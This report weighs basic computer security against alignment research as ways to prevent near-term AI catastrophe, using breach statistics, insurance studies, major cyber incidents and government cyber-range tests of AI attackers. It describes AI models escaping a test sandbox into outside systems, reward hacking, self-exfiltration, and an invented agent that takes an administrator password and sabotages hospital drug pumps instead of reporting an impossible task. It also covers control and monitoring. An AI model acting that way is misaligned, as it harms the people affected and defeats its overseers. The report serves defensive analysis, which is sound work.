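# Security Basics or Alignment Research: Which Does More to Reduce Near-Term AI Catastrophe Risk

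## What is being compared: security basics, alignment work and near-term catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Much of this work is either computer security, which keeps intruders out of systems and limits what they can do once inside, or alignment, which tries to make an AI system itself behave as its developers and users intend. The two require different skills and are mostly done by different people. In 2026, after AI models under test at several companies broke into outside computer systems, companies, governments and funders had a practical reason to ask which of the two does more to prevent a disaster in the next few years.

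The systems are mostly large language models, which developers train on massive collections of text, and the agents they build from them. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps with little human direction. A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download, run and alter these open-weight models.

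### The two kinds of work

Security basics are well-understood controls that need no new research: prompt patching, multi-factor login, least privilege (each account gets only the access its job requires), network separation, logging, backups, and vetting of staff and suppliers. For example, a company might fix known software flaws within days, require a second proof of identity at login so that a stolen password is not enough to get in, and keep its test machines on a network with no route to live systems. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced some repairs of this sort in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company responded in part by restricting internet access and tightening control over model weights.

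Alignment work is research and training meant to make a model's aims and conduct what its developers and users intend, and to check that they are. It is needed because of how developers make these systems. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that engineers do not write a model's rules and so cannot read them off the code. In the paper's simplest example, a robotic arm trained on human feedback to grasp objects learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people giving the feedback. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. Alignment work includes redesigning rewards so that such tricks no longer score well, training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, as Anthropic does with its Claude models, and testing whether a model still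 behaves well when it shows no sign of recognising the test.

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety community, criticizes leading developers for using "alignment" to mean the much easier challenge of AIs "doing approximately what you ask them to do", when the word once meant that things would go well even with vastly superhuman systems. The easier sense is the relevant one for the next three years, though readers who expect superhuman systems within that time will disagree.

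### Cases that fit neither heading neatly

Model-side safeguards stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Refusal training teaches the model to decline them, classifiers (separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs) block some of what refusals miss, and account bans remove customers who keep trying. These safeguards could count as either alignment or security, since refusal training uses the same tools as alignment and a classifier works much like a security tool such as a spam filter. They need their own category because they address the user's bad intentions, and a model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still cheat on the work it accepts. Developers can also switch safeguards off. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had disabled its production classifiers for the test that went wrong.

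Monitoring agents can be basic security, more advanced security or alignment work, depending on the method and purpose. OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts monitoring under its own heading, between hardening the infrastructure and aligning the models. Recording which machines an agent contacted, and raising an alarm when it uses a credential it should not have, is logging, which is basic security. Having a second program read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, is still a research topic. *AI security*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, classes such measures as "AI control", which means preventing a misaligned model from doing damage without first fixing the model, so they go beyond basic security. When developers use the same monitor to find out what training has taught a model and then correct it, they are doing alignment work.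 *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls control "a fine defense-in-depth strategy" but rejects it as an answer to a model that will circumvent its restrictions whenever it can.

Protecting data centres against a hostile government is security work, but it goes beyond the basics. RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of model weights from SL1, which can stop amateurs, to SL5, which can stop a leading state's best effort. The upper levels require new research and special hardware.

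A good argument for AI security may not support basic measures such as patching and passwords. Much of the AI security work that 80,000 Hours recommends is control research, hardware verification and defence against states. It calls conventional cybersecurity useful "but much less neglected" and sets it aside.

### Where the line for catastrophe falls

A California statute supplies usable numbers. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic when it is foreseeable and material and when a developer's frontier model would play a material part in a single incident on one of two scales: over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

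- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators just before the bill passed.

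In this comparison, a near-term catastrophe is a single AI-related event within about three years that kills dozens of people or more, or causes at least a billion dollars of damage. The scale follows SB 53, but the definition does not use the statute's list of conduct, which would leave out events that people on both sides worry about. For example, if a gang steered a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the cyberattack clause would probably not cover it, however many people died, because the gang would be supplying human oversight. The statute also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, although the legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller models may pose catastrophic risk in future.

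Most breaches fall far below this line. A leaked customer database harms a company and its customers but kills nobody. Even the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which the company called a "warning shot", did not reach the lower bar that SB 53 sets for a reportable "critical safety incident". A state emergency official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four reportable categories require actual harm, so the theft of a frontier model's weights becomes reportable only once somebody dies or is injured. They reasonably object that a reporting rule should produce information before the disaster. A definition of catastrophe, however, benefits from a high bar, because otherwise the number of small breaches would decide the argument. Since very few events, if any, lie above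 the line, the evidence has to come from smaller ones.

### Four pathways

Model theft gives someone a copy of a model's weights without the developer's permission. 80,000 Hours describes methods ranging from side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, to an employee copying files to a personal account. The thief can then run the model without the developer's classifiers or an account the developer could ban. A thief able to retrain the model can also remove its refusals and undo the developer's alignment work, so nearly all protection depends on preventing the theft. Any catastrophe would come later, when the thief or a buyer uses the model, and the eventual target's defences might still prevent it.

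Insiders can misuse a model without removing it from the developer's systems. Employees and contractors may have access to models that are more capable than any on sale and have fewer safeguards, and Arnold and Llerena expect that this gap may grow. An insider could use such a model to prepare an attack, or could tamper with training data so that later versions secretly work toward the insider's goals, which 80,000 Hours calls "secret loyalties". The usual remedies are vetting, least privilege and logging, which are easier to apply to a junior contractor than to a senior engineer whose job requires broad access.

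Misuse by outsiders covers customers who talk a model past its safeguards (a jailbreak) and anyone who downloads an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. Aligning a model to its user's wishes doesn't prevent this, because the user is the attacker. Patching and backups at the target, which is more likely to be a hospital or a water company than an AI developer, may stop a digital attack, but they don't stop a user from designing a biological virus. *Alignment is not all you need*, another LessWrong essay, argues that society can handle most misuse with existing measures, such as those that already hinder bioterrorists, and with better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

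An agent acting against its instructions is the pathway in which no person directs the harm. CNAS is especially concerned about self-exfiltration, where a model copies itself to outside systems and runs there beyond its operators' control, because that may be impossible to reverse. Whether a case belongs here depends on what people asked the model to do. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes an espionage campaign in which people directed Claude throughout, and a Claude model that escaped its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) after a simulated user told it to. Neither case belongs here, because neither model defied its instructions. The July incident does belong, because OpenAI's models did things nobody had asked for.

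The line between this pathway and misuse is blurry. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, because misusing an agent will increasingly mean telling it to go off and do something on its own. This is a fair concern for long, loosely specified jobs. It matters less for comparing remedies, since one can ask what would have stopped the harm without first deciding whether the person or the model was to blame.

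### The but-for test

The but-for test is whether the harm would still have happened without a given failure, with all else unchanged. In an invented example, a hospital group assigns an agent to clear a backlog of failing software tests, one of which cannot pass. Without reporting this, the agent looks for the expected answers, finds an administrator's password in an old script, and uses it to enter the live network, which nobody has separated from the test network. It then overwrites the settings for drug pumps at thirty hospitals, and sixty patients die.

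The patients would have lived if training had produced a model that stops and reports an impossible task, even with the network as open as before. They would also have lived if the IT department had separated the two networks, even though the agent would have behaved just as badly. Each failure passes the test, so security and alignment each get credit for preventing 100% of the deaths. The total is correctly 200%, because the harm needed both failures. Real cases can work the same way. For example, Anthropic reported that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact given it access.

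Now take ten invented catastrophes. Four needed both failures, three needed only the security failure, two needed only the model's misconduct, and one would have happened regardless. Security would have stopped seven and alignment six, which makes 70% and 60%, or 130% together. To find what both would achieve jointly, one subtracts the overlap:

70% + 60% − 40% = 90%.

Even if security would have stopped 70% of cases, alignment might have stopped some of those cases too.

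The test can also give too little credit. If the hospital's live network had a second open entrance that the agent would have found an hour later, closing either one alone would have saved nobody, so the test would assign no share to either. That is a reason to judge the basics as a bundle. It is also a problem for the assumption that "all else stayed the same", because a thief or a persistent agent who finds one entrance closed will try another.

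### Three questions and two positions

People arguing about priorities often conflate three questions that can have quite different answers. The first is what share of incidents security basics would stop. The second is what share of expected catastrophic harm they would stop, weighting each possible catastrophe by its probability and size. The third is what an additional unit of money or skilled people's time would achieve.

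An invented example shows how far apart the answers to the first two questions can be. Suppose that of 1,000 incidents, 999 cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. If the basics stop 900 of the small incidents but miss the large one, they prevent 90% of incidents and about 8% of the damage. If the large one is among the 900 they stop, they still prevent 90% of incidents, but about 99% of the damage. Neither share measures what more effort would achieve. A control that prevents a great deal of harm may already be in place almost everywhere, and more work on a neglected line of research may achieve a lot even if past work has achieved little.

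The case for putting security first is that an AI system, or a person using one, generally needs access to something before it can do great damage, and defenders already know how to deny access. 80,000 Hours holds that most of the worst outcomes are "downstream of security failures". Access controls work whatever the intruder's motives and do not require a scientific advance. Supporters can cite the July incident, in which test agents had access to a caching proxy. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, called that access "entirely unnecessary" in comments to The Stack, a technology news site. Supporters can also argue that alignment work does not restrain a thief who is able to retrain a stolen model.

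The case for putting alignment first is that security controls have to work every time against AI systems that keep getting better at finding vulnerabilities, including zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. CNAS argues that misalignment can arise without an attacker and that greater capability can make it worse. There is also commercial and military pressure to loosen security controls, because an agent is more useful when it has more access. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough" as models improve, and that developers have to fix the training itself. Mowshowitz adds that nobody knows how to do that yet.

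## Breach and insurance records: how many intrusions basic controls prevent

Police forces, insurers and security firms have recorded computer intrusions for decades, so there is far more data on security basics than on alignment work. This data can be used to estimate roughly what share of incidents the basics would stop, which is the first of the three questions. But nearly all of it concerns human attackers and ordinary targets, so a control that stops most password thieves may not stop whoever causes a catastrophe.

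### How attackers get in

The largest collection is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, compiles the report every year from its own investigations, public disclosures and the case files of almost a hundred contributors, including law enforcement, forensic firms and insurers. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 31,000 incidents, more than 22,000 of them confirmed breaches, at organisations in 145 countries. A breach here means that someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. An attack that only knocks a service offline counts as an incident but usually not as a breach, though a catastrophe could well take that form.

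Attackers began by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Verizon calculated this percentage from roughly 20,000 breaches, after excluding those that came from employees' mistakes or abuse of their access. It counted only the earliest step that investigators could identify.

Stolen credentials, mostly passwords, were the first step in 13% of breaches, down from 22%. Part of that fall comes from a change in categories, without which the figure would have been 16%. This year Verizon began to count pretexting (tricking someone with an invented story, often by phone) separately, and it often overlaps with the use of stolen credentials. Stolen credentials were used at some point in 39% of breaches. If an intruder gets in through an unpatched server and then uses an administrator's stolen password to reach the customer database, the breach counts toward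 the 31% and the 39% but not the 13%.

These percentages don't measure how many breaches a given control would have prevented. In the example, either a patch or a second login step might have saved the database, so both could pass the but-for test. In other cases neither would have, because the attacker had another way in. The figures do show that intruders mostly use familiar methods. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes its own list of recommended controls, notes in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that 83% of privilege escalation in the same data involved no software vulnerability. Privilege escalation is when an intruder gains more access than the first account had. Patching would not prevent these cases, but least privilege and careful configuration might.

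Some of the rise from 20% to 31% may come from how Verizon collected the data. The sample is large but not random. Its contributors change, and this year Verizon also collected data in bulk on major extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. A single campaign against a popular product can add many breaches that began the same way.

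### Why known holes stay open

Prompt patching is the obvious remedy for the 31%, but organisations are getting slower at it. Verizon combined scans of more than 13,000 organisations and looked for flaws listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The median time to fix such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, measured from when a scanner finds it in an organisation's systems to when the organisation has patched every copy.

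The 43-day figure understates the delay because it leaves out flaws that were not fully fixed. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws, down from 38% the year before. They did nothing about 16% and partly patched the rest, perhaps sometimes for good reasons.

Verizon attributes most of the decline to volume. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to deal with, up from 11. In a separate set of more than a billion scan records, instances to fix grew from 69 million in 2022 to 527 million in 2025. Defenders did more work than ever but still fell behind, with 35% of instances open after four weeks, compared with 27% in 2024. In every year, between 60% and 70% stayed open through the first week, however mature the organisation was. Verizon suggests that this may be close to a practical limit on how fast organisations can patch. If so, telling everyone to patch faster will achieve little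 without more staff, more automation or less software to patch, and the limit will matter more as AI tools find flaws faster.

More hopefully, a firm that can't patch everything could still patch the flaws that attackers exploit most often. Nearly half of the listed flaws with recent activity were exploited on almost every day of the year. About 80% of those had entered the public database of vulnerabilities before 2024, so organisations had had about two years to fix them.

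Calling a vulnerability "known" does not mean that victims could have patched it in time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, 204 of them "nationally significant", according to CPO Magazine's (2025) report on the agency's annual review. Three vulnerabilities, in Microsoft's SharePoint, Ivanti's remote-access products and Fortinet's management software, accounted for 29 of the 429, or about 7%. Attackers had begun to exploit all three before the makers released patches, so patching would have protected only the organisations that attackers reached later. Network separation or good logging might have limited the damage for the earliest victims.

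### Protected and unprotected accounts

Measuring how well a control works requires comparing people who have it with people who don't. Lists of entry points are not enough, because they include only the intrusions that succeeded.

The best-known comparison, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), covers business accounts on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. All six authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the service and one of the login apps they tested.

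Nobody knows how many accounts attackers take over, because many victims change their password and tell no one. The researchers borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to count drug users. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity and counted the ones that attackers had really taken over. The researchers then drew a random sample from all accounts to estimate what fraction of all takeovers this reviewed group contained, and divided the count by the fraction:

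estimated takeovers = takeovers found by reviewers ÷ fraction of takeovers that the reviewers saw

Among accounts with multi-factor login, reviewers found 1,525 takeovers, and the fraction was between 2.2% and 3.0%. That gives about 59,000 takeovers in all, or 0.0079% of such accounts. Among accounts without it, reviewers found 15,195 and the fraction was only about 0.2%, which gives about 7.1 million, or 1.0071%. The reduction in risk is calculated as for a vaccine:

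1 − 0.0079% / 1.0071% = 99.22%

This figure may overstate the effect of multi-factor login, because employers usually decide whether their staff must use it, and those that require it probably take other precautions too. A second test in the same paper is less affected by this problem. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 with multi-factor login where an attacker had demonstrably tried the password. The attacker had the right password in each case, so other precautions could hardly explain a failure to get in. Multi-factor login stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's app in just under 1%.

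So the control works very well for an account. An organisation has many accounts, and an intruder may need only one. Take an invented company with 10,000 accounts, all with multi-factor login and all facing the average risk that Meyer and colleagues estimated. Over the five months it should expect 0.79 takeovers, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000079)^10,000 ≈ 55%.

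Without multi-factor login, the company should expect about a hundred account takeovers. Multi-factor login greatly reduces that number, but an intruder is still more likely than not to get into at least one account. The harm depends on what that account can reach, so the benefit of multi-factor login depends partly on least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs.

How well multi-factor authentication is set up also matters. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) tested accounts at 71 websites to see what happens when a user loses the second factor. At many sites, anyone with access to the user's email could turn the protection off. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) notes that attackers can also trick a user into approving a login or steal the file that keeps a browser logged in.

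### Protected and unprotected firms

Insurance claims come closer to measuring harm to whole organisations. The most quoted figure concerns Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for organisations that have five basic controls in place: firewalls, secure settings, security updates, access control and malware protection. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister cited "recent insurance data" for the claim that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without the certificate, and said this proved that the scheme works. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, which it traces to the NCSC's 2023 review. The government runs the scheme and CyberSmart sells help with certification, so both have an interest in the scheme appearing effective.

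The 92% figure is weaker evidence than the minister said. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless firms 10%, and that only careful firms apply for the certificate. Certified firms will then make about 90% fewer claims than the rest even if the certificate does nothing. This is a serious worry because so few organisations apply. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* counted just over 31,000 certificates among more than five million eligible organisations, or fewer than 1%. Differences in who buys insurance may also distort the figure. Certification often comes with free cover, according to CyberSmart, whereas uncertified firms have to seek out a policy, and those that expect trouble are more likely to do so.

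The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the research firm Pye Tait Consulting to evaluate the scheme, including whether it had made the economy more resilient. In the firm's survey, 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. This is useful evidence of customer satisfaction, but it doesn't establish how many attacks the controls stopped.

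*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared individual controls by matching clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Hardening, which means switching off features and settings that a system doesn't need, had the strongest association, with firms that did it more than five times less likely to have an incident. Firms that used multi-factor login everywhere important were only 1.4 times less likely to have one. That is a reduction of about 29%, far below the 99% for single accounts. Both figures can be right, because attackers can still get into a firm with perfect logins through an unpatched server. But clients reported their own controls, and the study shares the weakness of the Cyber Essentials figure, because firms that harden their systems are likely to be better run in general.

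Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour, who both worked for the cyber insurer Coalition, reviewed this literature in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024). They ranked reducing the number of internet-exposed systems first and fast patching second. They found that multi-factor login protects individual accounts but that inconsistent use across an organisation undermines it. Their main conclusion is that results depend more on how well a firm implements a control than on whether it can say it has one.

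### What the comparisons leave out

Even a perfect comparison of protected and unprotected firms could overstate how much the controls benefit society, because attackers can switch to unprotected firms. Suppose a gang has the staff to extort 50 firms a year out of thousands it could attack. If a tenth of the firms installed good controls, the gang would extort 50 of the others. The protected firms' risk would fall almost to zero, but the total number of attacks would stay at 50. The controls reduce the total only when easy victims become scarce or each attack becomes more expensive.

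Attackers can switch methods as well as victims. In Verizon's data, intrusions shifted from stolen credentials to exploited vulnerabilities, as one would expect if multi-factor login were spreading and criminals were adapting. This is weak evidence, though, because the categories and data collection also changed.

Hindsight causes a different error. Investigators can nearly always find some control that would have stopped a breach, so it is easy to call the breach preventable, but the same gap may exist at thousands of firms that had no breach. In *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), SpyCloud, which sells protection against credential theft, stresses that 73% of ransomware victims had leaked credentials, or an infection that steals them, in the year before the attack. It also reports that small organisations in the data had a median of seven credential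 leaks a year and larger ones twenty. If leaks are that common, a large majority of victims would have had one in the previous year even if leaks never caused an attack. The 73% is informative only when compared with the figure for similar firms that were not attacked.

These objections lower the estimate, but I don't think any of them brings it close to zero, and most of them don't undermine the test with leaked passwords. I think the basics, properly applied, would stop most ordinary intrusions. No study here supports an exact percentage, least of all 92% or 99%.

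Basic controls have to be properly applied to work, and often they are not. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), 48% of breaches involved a supplier or other third party, and only 23% of third parties had completely fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts. Fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months, even though the fixes were already known. Woollacott's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has blamed the expected rise in AI-assisted attacks on vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long".

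Methods that already work could still prevent a lot of harm, which favours spending on security. But decades of advice, regulation and commercial pressure have not got firms to apply these methods, so another million dollars spent on the same efforts may achieve little. The money would probably do more if it paid for the work itself, such as engineers to patch a hospital's servers, or for software that is safe without any action by the customer.

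### Why the share may not carry over to catastrophes

Catastrophes are so rare that ordinary records contain almost nothing about them. According to CPO Magazine, the most serious incidents in the UK's 2025 review were 18 that the NCSC called "highly significant", one level below a national emergency. The median ransom in Verizon's data was $139,875. Victims' total losses are usually higher than the ransom, but a billion-dollar loss would be about 7,000 times that median. A control could stop 90% of the attacks in these records and still have no effect on a catastrophic one.

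Organisations whose failure could kill people also face different attackers from those behind most of the statistics. In Verizon's breach data, all the attackers at small and medium-sized businesses wanted money. At utilities, 71% of breaches involved espionage, which suggests government spies more often than ordinary criminals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a lecture in which Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that about 75% were probably linked to states.

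The designers of Cyber Essentials never claimed it would stop such attackers. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that they chose the five controls to resist an attack from the internet "using publicly known tools". The agency's more recent *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) describes the fundamentals as the best way to repel "many of the commodity attacks we see today", meaning cheap, mass-produced ones.

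There is some direct evidence of how much protection falls when attackers try harder. Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied consumer accounts at Google. Extra login checks stopped 100% of automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, which uses the same deceptive message on many people, but only 76% of targeted attacks, as Meyer and colleagues report. Someone who really wants to get in will also try more than once. If each targeted attempt has a 24% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

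1 − 0.76^5 ≈ 75%.

Real attempts are not independent, because one user's hardware key may stop all five. The calculation still shows how a control that stops most attacks can fail to stop most determined attackers. Logging and quick response can end the series after the second attempt.

Basic controls also matter against serious attackers. Spies and military hackers prefer easy methods too, and have no reason to use a zero-day on a target that has left a password exposed. Removing the easy ways in forces them to use expensive tools and take more risk of discovery. How often they need to do so is partly a historical question, and the largest past incidents are more informative about it than another 20,000 small ones.

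### The worst cyber incidents so far

Four incidents come up in nearly every discussion of cyber catastrophe. None involved an AI system, and at least two cost more than $1 billion.

In 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Andrew Witty, the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told a Senate committee that the criminals had used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal without multi-factor login. They released ransomware nine days later. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country could not bill for their work, and the attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion that year. The breach was almost entirely a failure of basic security. A second login step would very probably have blocked this route, and the criminals had no special reason to keep trying this target once it became difficult.

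In the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, criminals logged in through an old remote-access account that the company no longer used. The account had a password but no second factor, chief executive Joseph Blount told the Senate. The ransomware hit business computers, and the company itself shut down the pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel on the US East Coast, for about five days. Deleting the account would have prevented that login. The attack did much less direct damage than the one on Change Healthcare, although a longer fuel shutdown could plausibly have killed people.

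**NotPetya (2017)**, which caused more than $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate, is a less clear case. Russian military intelligence broke into a small Ukrainian tax software company and hid destructive code in an update, so customers who followed the standard advice to update promptly were infected. The code then spread inside each company through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including fully patched ones, so patching alone would not have stopped it. Separated networks and tighter administrator accounts would have limited the spread, and offline backups would have shortened the recovery. The shipping company Maersk could restore its directory of users and machines only because a power cut had disconnected one server in Ghana.

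Basic security controls would have prevented most of NotPetya's damage, but only if thousands of firms had applied several of them together. No single control applied by the firms themselves would have been enough.

**SolarWinds (2020)** is the hardest case for the security basics. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in updates to network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The spies then targeted about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies for further intrusion. Customers had no flaw to patch and no obvious reason to distrust a signed update from their supplier. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, later told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking the software's outgoing connections would have neutralised the malicious code, but that this was not practical for every agency. Basic prevention missed the campaign for months, until the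 security firm FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered it through basic monitoring when it noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's login.

Simple access controls would probably have stopped the two criminal attacks. Basic controls could also have greatly reduced the harm from the two state operations, but only if several were in place at once and applied more strictly than most organisations manage. People choose these four cases because they are famous, so they can't be used to estimate the percentage of intrusions that basic controls prevent. They do show that very large incidents don't always require brilliant attackers, since a missing login step was enough to allow a $3 billion loss.

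We cannot tell from these incidents how much alignment work would have prevented, because in every case people chose the target and directed the attack. The same is true of almost all the breach and insurance data. Even if basic controls would have stopped every one of these incidents, we still would not know how well they work against an AI system that attacks on its own initiative, or against a person who can run hundreds of capable agents at once.

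## Controlled tests: AI attackers against weak and hardened networks

Testers can build a network and tell a model to break into it, which partly shows how well ordinary defences hold up against an AI attacker. Breach records can't show this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after their release, has run such tests on a weakly defended network and on a hardened one. Researchers at several universities have also built ExploitGym, a benchmark that covers only one hacking skill but compares results with defences on and off. All of these tests measure only ability, because people instructed the models to attack and a model perfectly aligned to its users' wishes might have tried just as hard.

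### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network that testers build for practice attacks. They give the AI model a starting machine, standard hacking tools, a goal such as copying a certain database, and usually a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). The model then works alone, exploring the network, trying attacks, and changing its plan when a step fails. The testers repeat this several times because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt.

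Ranges test whether a model can string many steps together, and small differences in reliability matter a lot for that. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish

0.95^32 ≈ 19%

of its runs, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so the true effect is smaller, but it helps explain why scores on a range can rise from zero to nearly perfect within months.

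Unlike investigators of real breaches, testers know which defences were in place and see the failed attacks as well as the successful ones. But each range covers only one network, which may not resemble other organisations' networks.

### The Last Ones: a weakly defended network

The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company with weak defences. The model's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the designers left a 32-step route for it to find. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as grouped into nine milestones, so a model that gets stuck halfway still earns a partial score. The steps require different skills, including stealing credentials, moving between machines and figuring out how an unfamiliar program works.

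In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the range in three of ten runs. No publicly released model had finished it before. A later version finished it in six of ten runs, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten runs. Such systems run physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations, so this result is closer to the sort of attack that could kill people.

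These results are consistent with the view that security basics should come first. The Last Ones had weak defences and a planted attack route, and the obvious lesson is that companies shouldn't leave such routes open. Testing whether closing them is enough requires a hardened network.

### Zero Energy: a hardened network

The harder network, Zero Energy, imitates that of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute announced the first results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the institute built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design.

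The corporate, management and research parts of the network each had a separate directory of users and machines. Administrators used a dedicated workstation for privileged work, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and the machines ran automated protection. Some of these measures are security basics, especially the separation of networks and the tight control of administrators' access. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started on a machine that had network access but no login, and its only objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

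The institute tested three models from OpenAI:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, so models went from complete failure to complete success within about four months. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote in a post that the institute had spent five months building the range and had expected it to last much longer (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

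To succeed, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Cyber Essentials is meant to resist publicly known tools and was not designed for an attacker who can have new ones made during a $168 run.

The institute also concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' hacking ability. A model gets that rating if it meets either of two conditions. The first is finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, start to finish, when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy result is evidence for the second condition, but it is little evidence about the first because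 Zero Energy is not a real critical system.

### How hardened was it?

The network was weaker than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. The next version will test starts from outside and inside the network separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

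This caveat is serious for whether a model can get into a well-run company from the internet, but less so for what happens afterwards, because real attackers often get a foothold, even in companies that use multi-factor login. Specialists spent five months on a small network with no old systems and still left a misconfiguration of the kind that basic security is supposed to prevent, so a hospital with thousands of machines and a small IT department will probably have more.

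Two other weaknesses have received less attention. The institute had switched off several Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The machines' patches also dated from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks old when GPT-6.2 Astra was tested from 10 to 13 November. That is worse than the 43-day median in Verizon's data, though the two figures measure slightly different things. Fully updated machines with every protection on might have delayed the attacker longer, or even stopped it.

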